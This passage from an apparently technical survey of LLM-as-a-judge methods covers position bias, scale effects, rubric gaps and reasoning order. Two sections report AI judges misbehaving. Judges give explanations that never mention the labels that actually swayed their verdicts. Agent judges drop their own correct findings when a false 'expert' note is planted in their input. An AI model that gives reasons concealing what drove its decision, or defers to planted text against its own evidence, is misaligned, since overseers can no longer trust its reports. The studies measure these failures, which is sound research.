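Most changes were small. When GPT-4o changed a score after the list was reversed, it moved the score by 1.2 points on average. Li and colleagues did not subtract the changes that occur when the same prompt is repeated, even at temperature 0, so part of every figure is noise. The order effects are another case of position bias. Sensitivity to labels would be a new bias, because "B" and "4" have the same description and the same place in the list, but its size is unknown without a repeat test.

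Li and colleagues recommend unconventional formats, such as descending scales or letter grades, because these sometimes raised agreement with humans. The evidence is weak, because most differences in correlation are about 0.01 to 0.03 and their direction varies with the judge. Roman numerals helped GPT-4o slightly on BiGGen Bench but hurt DeepSeek-V3. They also advise against random orders, yet these gave GPT-4o its highest correlation with human scores on BiGGen Bench, 0.595 compared with 0.567 for the usual scale.

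Random orders did reduce agreement for most of the other judges. This is compatible with the results of Xu and colleagues, who averaged several random orders for each answer. Li and colleagues used only one, so the order may have helped some answers and hurt others.

They also tested reference answers that came with a score. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o took turns writing answers that deserved a 1, 2, 3 or 4 and checking each other's work. When the prompt included one of these references, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give scores close to the reference's. A supplied rating had the same effect on reviews of research papers.

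A reference labelled 5 did not have such a strong pull, and it produced some of the highest agreement with humans on both datasets where Li and colleagues tried it. It changed 35% to 49% of the scores, but they compared it with a prompt that had no reference, so many of these changes were probably corrections. If a scoring prompt includes a reference, one with full marks is the safest choice.

### Reversing what the numbers mean

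In the tests so far, a higher score always meant a better answer. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed this, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 very poor. They then converted the scores back:

converted score = 6 − reversed score

A judge that finds an answer excellent should write 5 on the normal scale and 1 on the reversed scale, where a 1 counts as a 5. A judge that tends to write 4 whatever the scale means would write 4 both times, and the second 4 would count as a 2.

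Seven judges took this test on five benchmarks. Each also scored every answer a second time on the normal scale, which shows how often its scores change by chance. These are some of the results on SummEval:

| Judge | Same score on repetition (%) | Same score after reversal (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90 | 65 | 25 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98 | 81 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86 | 82 | 4 |
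| Qwen3.5-27B | 81 | 78 | 3 |

Gemma and GPT-5.4 kept nearly the same share of scores after the scale was reversed, but Gemma almost never changes a score by chance, so the reversal caused most of its changes, while most of GPT-5.4's were noise. Across all judges and benchmarks, the reversal changed more scores than chance did in 34 of 35 cases, and in 25 of those the difference was larger than 2 points and clearly not due to chance. This is a new bias, in which judges favor certain numbers partly regardless of what those numbers stand for.

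For six of the seven judges, the bias was weakest when they scored a summary's factual consistency, which they could check against the source text, and strongest when they scored its coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges rely less on numbers when they have something external to compare with. This does not explain every result, since safety was the second most affected quality on BiGGen Bench even though its criteria are fairly explicit.

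Kim and colleagues propose scoring each answer on both the normal and the reversed scale and averaging the results. Compared with a single score on the normal scale, this raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases and accuracy on pairs with a known winner in 17 of 21. But this method calls the judge twice, so it should also be compared with averaging two scores from the same scale. In an appendix, they did this for four open judges, averaging two normal scores, two reversed scores, or one of each. Averaging one of each did not clearly beat both alternatives in any of the 20 combinations of judge and benchmark.

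With Gemma as the judge on RewardBench, mixing one normal and one reversed score was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than using two normal scores, but only 0.2 points more accurate than using two reversed ones, so the reversed scale was better for this judge. Mixing the directions protects a developer from unknowingly picking the worse one. Apart from that protection, the gain seems to come mainly from averaging two scores, which also reduces ties.

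### Numbers that judges prefer

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested how a scale's numerical range affects scores. They had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on thirteen scales, including 0 to 5, 0 to 100 and unusual ones such as 0.74 to 1.48. They then converted all scores to a range from 0 to 100 and compared them with those from the 0-to-5 scale. Across the other twelve scales, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points. On the 0.74-to-1.48 scale, 24.0% did.

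Further tests with unusual ranges point to a cause. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge gave a score of exactly 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. Converted, that is

(7.0 − 6.2) / (7.2 − 6.2) = 0.80

or 80 out of 100. On the 0-to-5 scale, the same judge gave full marks in 78.9% of cases. Many answers thus fell from 100 to 80 because the judge preferred a round number to the actual maximum. A scale from 1.3 to 2.04 caused much less trouble, because the judge's favourite score there was 2.0, which converts to 95.

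Few people would grade answers on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, and the choice between ordinary scales affects scores less. Switching from 0–5 to 0–10 moved 5% to 10% of scores by more than 10 points on five benchmarks, and 20% on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions. Much of this could be noise, because the range study does not subtract the changes that occur when a judge simply scores the same answer again. In the scale-reversal study, GPT-5-mini gave the same score twice in only 64% to 83% of cases. The preference for round numbers, however, is a systematic bias and is probably related to the one that scale reversal reveals.

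Models differ widely in how sensitive they are to the scoring range. Kim and colleagues compared the 0-to-5 scale with the 0.74-to-1.48 scale on science and mathematics questions. The share of scores that moved by more than 10 points was 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B.

The most effective remedy tested was an instruction to give the maximum score to any fully correct or excellent answer. On mathematics problems scored from 6.2 to 7.2, it cut the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, where quality is a matter of judgment, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. These results compare scores with the judge's own scores on the 0-to-5 scale, so they do not show that the scores became more accurate. The instruction could also make a judge too generous.

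These tests did not use detailed rubrics. The preference for round numbers may be weaker with a score-level rubric, because it defines what earns the top score. The simplest precaution is to use a scale with a round maximum.

### Criteria judged side by side

Putting all the criteria in one prompt takes the least compute, but their order then affects the scores. Xu and colleagues found this for 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. Moving a criterion from its lowest-scoring position to its highest-scoring one typically raised its average score by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, and at most by 0.8. For example, Qwen3.5-9B's engagement scores for stories were 0.52 points above their average when that criterion came first and 0.25 points below when it came fourth.

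Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no position bias within the scale, showed this effect. Averaging over different orders of the criteria clearly improved the correlation with human ratings in 6 of 12 cases. Random orders again did about as well as balanced ones.

Averaging over orders does not help if a verdict depends on which other criteria are in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this dependence "rubric interference". It compares judging each criterion on a list in a separate call with judging the whole list in one call.

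On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of criteria. But all the verdicts on an answer matched in only 36% of cases. The second figure follows largely from the first. With ten criteria and independent changes, one would expect full agreement in

0.887¹⁰ ≈ 0.30

or 30% of cases. Noise explains little of the difference, because judges agreed with themselves at least 98% of the time when they repeated an evaluation. At that rate, all ten verdicts would match in about 82% of cases.

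Criteria that share a prompt interfere with each other more as their number grows. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions, Qwen3-32B's scores on a scale from 0 to 4 moved by 0.20 points on average when two criteria shared a prompt and by 0.36 when eight did. Qwen3-32B kept all its original scores for only 20% of answers after the researchers added criteria from unrelated conversations, and for 22% after they reordered the list.

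In one example from FLASK, the task was to fill in a missing term about managing ethical issues in business. The answer was plausible but cited no source. When the judge scored each criterion separately, it gave the answer 3 for comprehension, 3 for factuality and 4 for readability. When all three criteria were in one prompt, comprehension rose to 4, factuality fell to 2 and readability stayed at 4. Both totals are 10, so the total doesn't show the change.

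One reason may be that the judge writes its analyses one after another, so each analysis can influence the next. In ten ResearchQA samples, Qwen3-14B directed about 17% of its attention to its analysis of the first criterion while writing its analysis of the second. Attention measures which parts of the text a model draws on, but it does not prove that the first analysis changed the second verdict.

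Separate calls prevent this interference but require more tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). If a question and answer take up 2,000 tokens and each of ten criteria takes up 50, ten separate calls require 10 × 2,050 = 20,500 input tokens, while a joint call requires 2,500.

The extra cost does not clearly make the verdicts more accurate. On HealthBench, the researchers compared each judge's verdicts with those of GPT-4.1:

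| Judge | Agreement, separate calls (%) | Agreement, one joint call (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0 | 81.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.2 | 72.6 |

The two smallest judges agreed more with GPT-4.1 in a joint call, and the two larger ones agreed slightly more in separate calls. GPT-4.1 can also misjudge, so these differences do not show which format is better. The paper acknowledges that related criteria can sometimes provide useful context.

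Interference is a new bias because it occurs only when one prompt contains several criteria. The paper's remedy is to train the judge to give the same verdicts whether it scores the criteria together or separately. Without that training, separate calls are worth the extra computation when a single criterion matters a lot, such as whether a medical answer gives a safe dose, or when someone wants to compare results from lists of different lengths. For a quick ranking with a fixed list, a few joint calls with the criteria in random order take less computation, but they average out only the effect of order.

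### Predicting a verdict from the criterion alone

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's verdicts can be predicted without seeing the answers. Four models answered HealthBench questions, and Qwen2.5-7B judged whether each answer met its criteria. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict these verdicts from the text of the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the answers, compared with 50% for guessing.

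Verdicts that can be predicted from the criterion alone are not by themselves evidence of bias. A perfect judge could produce them too, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. If most answers mention seeing a doctor but few give the exact dose of a drug, knowing the criterion is enough to make a good guess at the verdict.

Bagaria and colleagues recognised this problem and ran two further tests. In the first, Mistral-7B wrote two answers to each of 500 questions, one that met a criterion and one that violated it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, should have accepted the first and rejected the second, and it did so for 37.7% of the 493 usable pairs. It did the reverse for 17.8% and gave both answers the same verdict for the rest. A judge that flipped a coin for each answer would get 25% of pairs right and 25% reversed, so Qwen2.5-7B did only somewhat better than chance.

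In the second test, the answer stayed the same and Mistral-7B reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as expected for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's. In most of the failures, the judge decided that the answer met neither the criterion nor its opposite, which happened for 82% of Gemma's answers and 65% of Llama's.

Sometimes an answer should fail both a criterion and its opposite. If one criterion asks for advice to take aspirin and the other asks for advice against it, an answer that never mentions aspirin fails both. The researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand, but they do not report how many answers could properly fail both versions. The first test is more convincing because one of its two answers was supposed to pass.

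This small model from 2024 often failed to apply criteria properly. The results do not show that the wording of a criterion caused its verdicts, and Bagaria and colleagues do not claim that it did. It is also unclear whether stronger judges have the same problem. Rubric artifacts are therefore a possible but unproven bias, and the paper tests no remedy. Its two-answer test is still a useful way to check a judge before adopting it, as long as a person or a strong model writes the answers.

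### What the rubric leaves out

The HealthBench list for the woman in labour has no criterion that would clearly penalise a dangerous drug dose, so a response loses no points for such an error when a program adds up the score. A judge giving an overall score could still lower it for the error, but the list draws the judge's attention to the listed criteria instead. Chen and colleagues call this a structural effect of naming criteria, which permits judges to ignore everything else.

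*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats "Missing Criteria" as a distinct flaw, which occurs when a request implies a checkable requirement that no criterion covers. Every judge that follows the rubric overlooks the same fault every time. Unlike position bias, the flaw therefore does not make scores unstable, and repeated calls or additional judges cannot reveal it.

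According to Chen and colleagues, rubrics written by models tend to focus on surface features such as format and length, and neglect unstated requirements such as safety and whether a task is feasible. This flaw can cancel out the benefits of using a rubric. They cite a study of 1,147 difficult pairs in which replacing these rubrics with human-written ones raised judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. In another study they cite, simple model-written rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%.

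Models may already have generated the criteria that are missing from their final rubrics. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) compares the criteria in a pool of candidates with those that remain after selection, and concludes that selection is the weak point. If so, asking a model for more criteria will not help much unless the selection also improves. An expert could choose the criteria from a long list drafted by a model.

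*Rubricon* (2026), a method for writing and improving rubrics, includes a procedure for filling gaps:

1. List what a good answer needs, and keep only specific items that a grader can check, such as a fact, a threshold, a warning or a necessary follow-up step.
2. For each item, check whether the current rubric would penalise an answer that left it out.
3. If it would not, add a criterion. If the item contains several independent requirements, give each its own criterion.

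The second step applies even when the model answer already includes the item, since a weaker answer might not. The method also checks whether an answer could satisfy a criterion and still be wrong about the main question. Such a criterion should have little or no weight. For the woman in labour, the procedure could add an item on safe drug doses. But when the judge considers all the criteria in one prompt, each new one adds to the interference, so separate calls become more valuable as the list grows.

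Chen and colleagues describe a proof that for any finite set of criteria, some standard of quality is completely uncorrelated with the rubric's scores. For instance, a rubric for accuracy and clarity could be useless to someone who cares only about humour. The proof concerns the worst case, so we can conclude little from it about a rubric written for one question. It is a better argument against using the same rubric for every question.

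A rubric can also list every important criterion without stating how to weigh them. Suppose one travel plan has two routes but no prices, and another has one route with prices. If the rubric requires both routes and prices without stating which matters more, either plan could win, and a judge that has to choose must set the weights itself. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) found 577 verdicts that stayed the same in both answer orders although the rubric did not support them. All 577 favoured the answer that met more criteria, even though the experiment had ruled out deciding that way.

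Measuring a judge's agreement with people cannot detect this problem, because both may use the same unstated weights. A rubric can address it by stating the trade-offs, though many pairs may still be left undecided. Under the strictest rule, an answer wins only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. On HUMAINE, a dataset with human scores for each criterion, stating some of the trade-offs raised the share of pairs settled by only 2.5 percentage points over that rule.

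## Asking for reasoning before the verdict

A language model writes its output one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far. Suppose a prompt asks a judge for two sentences of reasons and then for A, B or TIE. When the model chooses the letter, its reasons are already part of the text, so they can change the choice. If the prompt asks for the letter first, the model chooses it from the prompt alone, and the two sentences that follow can only defend it:

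reasons first: P(verdict | prompt, reasons)

verdict first: P(verdict | prompt)

Two prompts that request the same content can therefore produce different verdicts.

A judge's reasoning can be prompted or built in. In prompted reasoning, often called chain-of-thought, the prompt asks for an explanation before the verdict, usually a few sentences. In one variant, the judge first writes its own answer to the question. A model with built-in reasoning is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, often in text the user does not see. It does this even when the prompt asks for the verdict first, so the order of the verdict and explanation in the visible output should matter less. An explanation after the verdict may help a reader, but it comes too late to change the recorded verdict.

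### A different score or a better one

In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) compared two methods of asking a model for a rating, to find which parts of each make the ratings correlate better with human ones. G-Eval ends its prompt with "score only", which rules out any explanation. Chiang and Lee's own earlier method asks a question such as "How fluent is the sample?" and leaves the form of the reply open.

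Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, directly tested the order of output, but without human ratings. They collected 25 sets of dialogues written by a language model, each with at least one problem, such as repetition or a contradiction. Several OpenAI models scored each set ten times on a scale from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). The table shows the average scores for one of the two output formats they tried.

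| Model version | Score only | Score, then reasons | Reasons, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

The June version of GPT-4 gave higher scores when it wrote its reasons first, which made it harsher, because a high score means severe problems. The reasons were similar in both orders. The scores probably differed because the prompt told the models to give more weight to the number of issues than to their impact, and a model that writes its reasons first can count the issues it has listed before it gives a score. The differences shrank when Chen, Chu and Nakayama removed the prompt's special rules, which fits this explanation. The November version of GPT-4 gave almost the same score in both orders.

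A shift from 3.26 to 5.34 does not show that the scores became more accurate. Suppose three sets of dialogues score 2, 3 and 5 when the judge gives the score first, and 4, 5 and 7 when it gives its reasons first. Their order and their correlation with any human ratings are the same in both cases. The change still matters if a developer rejects everything that scores 5 or more, because the number of rejected sets rises from one to two, but only human labels could show whether the newly rejected set deserved rejection.

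### Built-in reasoning and bias

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench with built-in reasoning switched on and off. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, reasoning raised average accuracy over four categories from 79.1% to 89.7% and needed about 1.8 times as much computation.

They then tested the 4-billion-parameter model for bias on a sample of 1,000 pairs. They swapped the answers, padded the worse one, or added a sentence that should not affect the verdict, such as a claim that 90% of people prefer one answer. The table shows how consistent the judge remained. The last two columns show how many points reasoning added in two of the four categories.

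| Change | Reasoning off (%) | Reasoning on (%) | Gain, chat | Gain, maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 83.4 | 91.3 | 0.0 | +20.0 |
| Claim about the majority | 86.6 | 91.8 | +1.3 | +11.1 |
| Named author, such as ChatGPT | 91.2 | 93.2 | −0.8 | +10.1 |
| Author's demographic group | 87.8 | 93.2 | −0.1 | +11.6 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 89.2 | 93.8 | +0.7 | +12.2 |
| Worse answer padded | 73.9 | 83.5 | – | +6.8 |

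Average consistency improved for every type of bias, but the gains were largest in maths and code, where the judge can work out which answer is right. On ordinary chat questions, reasoning made almost no difference. On difficult chat questions, consistency fell by 2 points when an author was named. Reasoning thus seems to help mostly by leaving the judge undecided on fewer pairs.

Part of the improvement comes from verdicts becoming more stable in general. The irrelevant sentence, about an assistant who volunteers at an animal shelter, gives a rough idea of how often verdicts change for no good reason. It changed 10.8% of verdicts without reasoning and 6.2% with it, while swapping the answers changed 16.6% and 8.7%. The excess due to position therefore fell from about 6 points to 2.5, a smaller drop than in the raw figures. Jayarao and colleagues ran the models at temperatures of 0.6 and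 0.7 and did not measure how often a verdict changes when the same prompt is repeated.

Reasoning did not make up for a lack of ability or clear standards. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on safety and on difficult chat questions, no better than guessing. On safety, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 87.7% with reasoning, but 95.3% with a detailed rubric and no reasoning. The rubric defined a proper refusal and penalised refusing harmless requests. A model may not arrive at these rules by thinking longer.

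### How an explanation narrows the scores

Wang, Zhang and Choi found that short, prompted explanations often make scoring worse. Their argument concerns the probabilities behind a score. Suppose a judge that gives no explanation assigns these probabilities to two answers:

| Score | 6 | 7 | 8 | Most likely score (mode) | Average score (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 7 | 7.1 |
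| Answer Y | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 7 | 6.7 |

The modes are tied, but the probability-weighted means show a slight preference for X. If the judge explains itself first, it settles on one view of each answer and might then assign a probability of 0.97 to a 7 and 0.03 to a 6 for both answers. Both means would then be 6.97 and would no longer show a preference for X.

If the probabilities without an explanation reflect all the explanations the judge might have written, the loss has a simple form:

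total variance = average variance within one explanation + variance between explanations

When a judge writes a single explanation before scoring, the variance of its score covers only the scores it could give after that explanation and leaves out the variation between explanations it could have written. In the tests, the remaining variance was small. On a scale from 1 to 9, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench was about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 with one.

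The table shows accuracy on RewardBench when Wang, Zhang and Choi used the mean. For the comparisons, they averaged the probabilities from both answer orders.

| Judge | Scoring, explained (%) | Scoring, unexplained (%) | Comparing, explained (%) | Comparing, unexplained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7 | 79.3 | 74.2 | 68.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.8 | 72.1 | 63.9 | 59.1 |
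| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6 | 75.2 | 69.7 | 48.8 |

When the judges scored answers and each score was the mean of the judge's probability distribution, leaving out the explanation raised accuracy by 6.5 points on average. The average gain was only 1.4 points when the score was the mode, so most of the benefit comes from keeping the probabilities spread out and taking their mean. A developer who can read only the final score therefore has much less reason to drop the explanation.

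When comparing two answers, the three small models did much better when they explained their reasoning first. For weak judges, which struggle with comparisons, the help from reasoning seems to outweigh the lost information. Jayarao and colleagues also found that small models improved at comparing answers, but they did not test scoring, which is the main difference between the two studies. Wang, Zhang and Choi used only one prompt of each kind and asked for brief explanations. They did not try averaging over several explanations, which might restore some of the lost spread.

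Asking for an explanation can make a judge more accurate but overconfident. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o chose the winner correctly in 87.3% of comparisons with an explanation and 85.9% without. But its mean squared error rose from 0.101 to 0.136 with an explanation, because the explained verdicts were close to certain even when they were wrong.

Explanations also changed the form that position bias took. Let g be the amount by which GPT-4o's probability for an answer changes when the order is swapped, so that g = 1 is a complete reversal. On RewardBench, with and without an explanation:

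| | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Average of g | 0.086 | 0.087 |
| Average of g² | 0.083 | 0.037 |

The average change was the same with and without an explanation. With an explanation, the average squared change was also nearly equal to the average change. Squaring shrinks any number between 0 and 1, so this can happen only if almost every change is close to 0 or 1. GPT-4o therefore reversed its preference almost completely on about 9% of pairs and barely changed it on the rest. Without an explanation, its preference shifted slightly on many pairs. Averaging both orders works better for small shifts, because the average still shows which answer the judge preferred overall, whereas after a complete reversal it is close to one half and shows very little.

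### Putting the verdict first

Putting the score first also uses far fewer tokens. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (June 2026), Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues used an open model, OLMo2-32B, to score hundreds of thousands of short texts from 0 to 2 on qualities such as fluency. Their first prompt, taken from earlier work, asked for an explanation and then a score. When they reversed the order, the scores agreed better with human ones, and the judge needed about 10 tokens per text instead of 150.

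The paper gives no figures for the comparison, so it is unclear how much the agreement improved. With the score first, the kappa between the judge and human raters was 0.78 for whether a text contained a given concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for whether the text followed its instruction. The raters were the researchers themselves, though they did not know which method had produced each text. Ten tokens leave no room for an explanation, so the result supports asking for the score alone. The task was also simple, since deciding whether a sentence mentions carrots requires less reasoning than checking a proof.

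*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) compared judges that wrote a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. Two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, checked whether answers to medical and scientific questions met the criteria in a rubric. The study then trained two small models on these verdicts, and a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained models on four benchmarks. This gave 16 combinations of trained model, judge and benchmark.

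Verdict-then-critique produced the best trained model in 12 of the 16 combinations, including two ties. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated training runs, and the advantage depends almost entirely on the judge. The table shows the average gain over critique-then-verdict, in points out of 100.

| Judge | Verdict only | Verdict, then critique |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.8 | +1.8 |
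| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a weak judge writes inaccurate critiques, which make its verdicts less accurate. This would explain why Qwen did worse with the critique first. GPT-OSS-20B may write better critiques, but it also has built-in reasoning, so it may have reasoned through each criterion before answering in either format.

The explanation does not account for the gap between the two formats that start with the verdict. In both, the judge gives its verdict before writing any critique, so the critique can't have improved the verdict. The extra point must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance differences between training runs.

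The judges also accepted more criteria as met when they gave the verdict first, which raised both correct and incorrect acceptances. Verdict-then-critique was the most accurate format in five of eight settings, but the correct labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models, so accuracy here means agreement with those models rather than with people.

In seven of eight settings, critiques written after the verdict also supported it more often than critiques written before it, as one would expect of text written to defend a decision. Even a critique that fully supports its verdict may leave out what caused the verdict.

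### What the written reasons leave out

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested whether judges admit to being influenced by irrelevant labels. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. People had written all the texts. The procedure had three steps:

1. Add a label to each text, for instance that the first dates from 2025 and the second from 1950. Ask the judge for the better text and a short reason.
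2. Exchange the labels, leave the texts where they are, and ask again.
3. Compare how often the judge chose the first text, and check whether any reason mentions the labels.

Each row of the table shows how many percentage points more often the judge chose the first text when it had the row's first label than when it had the other label. Position bias cancels out of this difference because the texts stay in the same order.

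| Labels | GPT-4o, ELI5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ELI5 | GPT-4o, LitBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash, LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, not 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Human, not a language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Human, not unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Language model, not unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

In a further test on ELI5, the label "human expert" gained 18 points over "unknown" with GPT-4o. The smallest shifts involve only a few verdicts and may be chance, but the largest are clear. Some may even be sensible, since a scientific explanation from 1950 could be out of date, but a reader would still want to know that the date decided the verdict. The judges' reasons never mentioned the labels and instead discussed clarity, fluency and completeness.

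If a judge's explanations never mention a bias, even when it decides the verdict, then an explanation that omits the bias is not evidence that the verdict was fair. Suppose a label decides 30% of verdicts. If the explanations mentioned the label in half of those cases, an explanation that omitted it would lower the probability that the label had decided the verdict to 0.15 / 0.85, or about 18%. If the explanations never mention the label, the probability stays at 30%, however careful the explanation sounds.

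The prompt in this study required the verdict before the reason, so the results concern explanations written after the fact. Reasons written first might be more revealing. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that investigate an AI agent's work before deciding on it. These judges can run code, open files and query databases. Brown and colleagues added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and dataset.

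In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge queried the database and confirmed that all 200 had arrived. Without the note, the judge passed the work, but with the note it deferred to the expert and failed the work.

A panel of three models sorted the overturned verdicts by cause. In 67% of these verdicts from one Claude judge and 75% from the other, the judge investigated and reached the correct conclusion in its own words, but then gave the verdict in the note, as in the database case. Smaller judges more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence.

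The note swayed the Claude judges slightly more often when their investigations took more steps, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.23, but it swayed the two open models less often. The pattern in the Claude judges may be partly because hard cases need more steps and also leave more room for doubt.

Asking for reasons first therefore helps find some errors. If the judge writes that all the rows arrived but gives the verdict "fail", a program or a person can flag the contradiction. Reasoning that matches the verdict does not show that the judge was unaffected by the note, because the note may have shaped the reasoning from the start. Finding out whether a label affects a judge requires changing the label and checking whether the verdict changes.

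### Checking a verdict for bias afterwards

A judge can also reason about bias after it has given a verdict, and then decide again. In October 2026, Yin, Wu and colleagues, in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested this with three models and seven kinds of bias. The method takes three calls:

1. The judge chooses an answer without explaining its choice.
2. The same model sees the question, the answers, the choice and a description of one bias. It reasons step by step about whether that bias affected the choice, and ends with yes or no.
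3. The model sees this analysis and makes a final choice.

They compared this second look with adding a warning about the bias to the original prompt, which takes less compute. Each test had 500 items. For position bias, the table shows how often the judge gave the same verdict in both orders, and the other rows show accuracy. Each cell lists the results for the standard prompt, the warning and the second look.

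| Bias | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | gpt-oss-120b (%) | Gemma 4 26B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 87.4 / 85.6 / 91.8 | 80.0 / 83.9 / 78.2 | 83.7 / 86.4 / 87.8 |
| Length | 94.0 / 95.2 / 98.6 | 95.0 / 94.4 / 95.8 | 76.4 / 75.4 / 91.6 |
| Claimed majority | 95.4 / 96.8 / 97.4 | 88.4 / 89.0 / 92.8 | 90.2 / 95.8 / 96.2 |
| Positive tone | 86.4 / 90.8 / 89.8 | 86.2 / 86.0 / 89.4 | 78.9 / 81.2 / 82.5 |
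| Invented citations | 78.8 / 90.6 / 84.4 | 71.2 / 82.8 / 82.4 | 51.0 / 74.8 / 65.6 |
| Confident wording | 99.0 / 99.0 / 99.4 | 92.4 / 96.0 / 96.2 | 92.8 / 96.4 / 96.2 |
| Formatting | 97.6 / 96.8 / 98.4 | 95.2 / 94.6 / 97.2 | 91.2 / 90.8 / 95.6 |

The second look beat the standard prompt in 20 of 21 cases. The exception was position bias in gpt-oss-120b, which got slightly worse. Some of the gains were tiny, such as Claude's improvement on confident wording, which was two items out of 500. Claude's result for position after a second look also varied between parts of the study, at 91.2%, 91.8% and 92.6%.

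It is less clear that thinking about bias caused the gains, because the standard prompt forbids any explanation and the second look also gives the judge its first chance to reason in writing. The length test uses maths problems, so Gemma's rise from 76.4% to 91.6% could come partly from working through the problem. A fair control would ask the judge to reconsider step by step without mentioning bias, but Yin and colleagues did not include one.

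In their closest test, Claude looked for "any systematic bias" without being told which kind. They concluded that this was nearly as effective as naming the bias, but it gained an average of 1.8 points over the seven tests, compared with 3.1 when the prompt named the bias. On the length test, the general prompt added only 0.8 points and the specific one 4.6, so Claude's gain on length came mostly from being told to consider length.

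The warning worked better than the second look against invented citations with all three models. In a typical item, a false answer cites a 2021 paper as evidence that phones die if charged past 100%. Claude initially got 106 of the 500 items wrong. The second look corrected 28 of those errors, and the warning corrected 62.

This seems to happen because, in the second look, the model is asked whether its choice was biased, not whether it was right. One question was which link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism confirmed. Claude had chosen the answer that the paper documented a link with vaccination. In its second look, it wrote that the paper was fraudulent and had confirmed nothing, but it concluded that the choice was unbiased because the answer fitted the question, and kept the wrong answer. The prompt had also told it to report bias only on clear evidence. The first call leaves no record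 of why the model made its choice, so in the second it can only guess.

The warning's success needs a further test because, in the items for citations, confident wording and formatting, the wrong answer always has the suspicious feature. A judge that marked down every answer with a citation would score very well on the citation items, and some judges from 2026 already penalise citations. The warning might therefore replace a bias towards citations with one against them. Adding items in which the correct answer has the citation would show whether it does.

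Brown and colleagues tested both true and false notes from the expert. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, a false note overturned 18% of correct verdicts, and a true note corrected 30% of wrong ones. A one-line warning to distrust earlier reviews cut these figures to 5% and 12%, so it reduced the expert's influence whether the note was right or wrong. An audit after the verdict, which overturned a "fail" if the judge had cited no specific failure, reduced the harmful changes only from 18% to 16% and the helpful ones from 30% to 29%.

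## The protocols compared and combined

Most of the studies so far test one change at a time, each with its own judges and data, so their gains are hard to compare. Soumik ran several protocols on the same pairs with five judges: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The pairs include 400 from MT-Bench with human labels, 200 from LLMBar, and 375 built to isolate single biases.

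### Five ways of asking

The study lists nine strategies, but its main comparison covers five:

- The plain prompt asks for a verdict (A, B or tie) with reasoning, and little else.
- Order swapping runs the plain prompt in both orders and records a tie unless the verdicts match.
- The rubric prompt has the judge score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5, then give a verdict.
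- The reasoning prompt requires a step-by-step analysis before the verdict.
- The combined protocol puts the rubric and the analysis in one prompt and runs it in both orders, with the same rule for ties.

The combined prompt could look like this:

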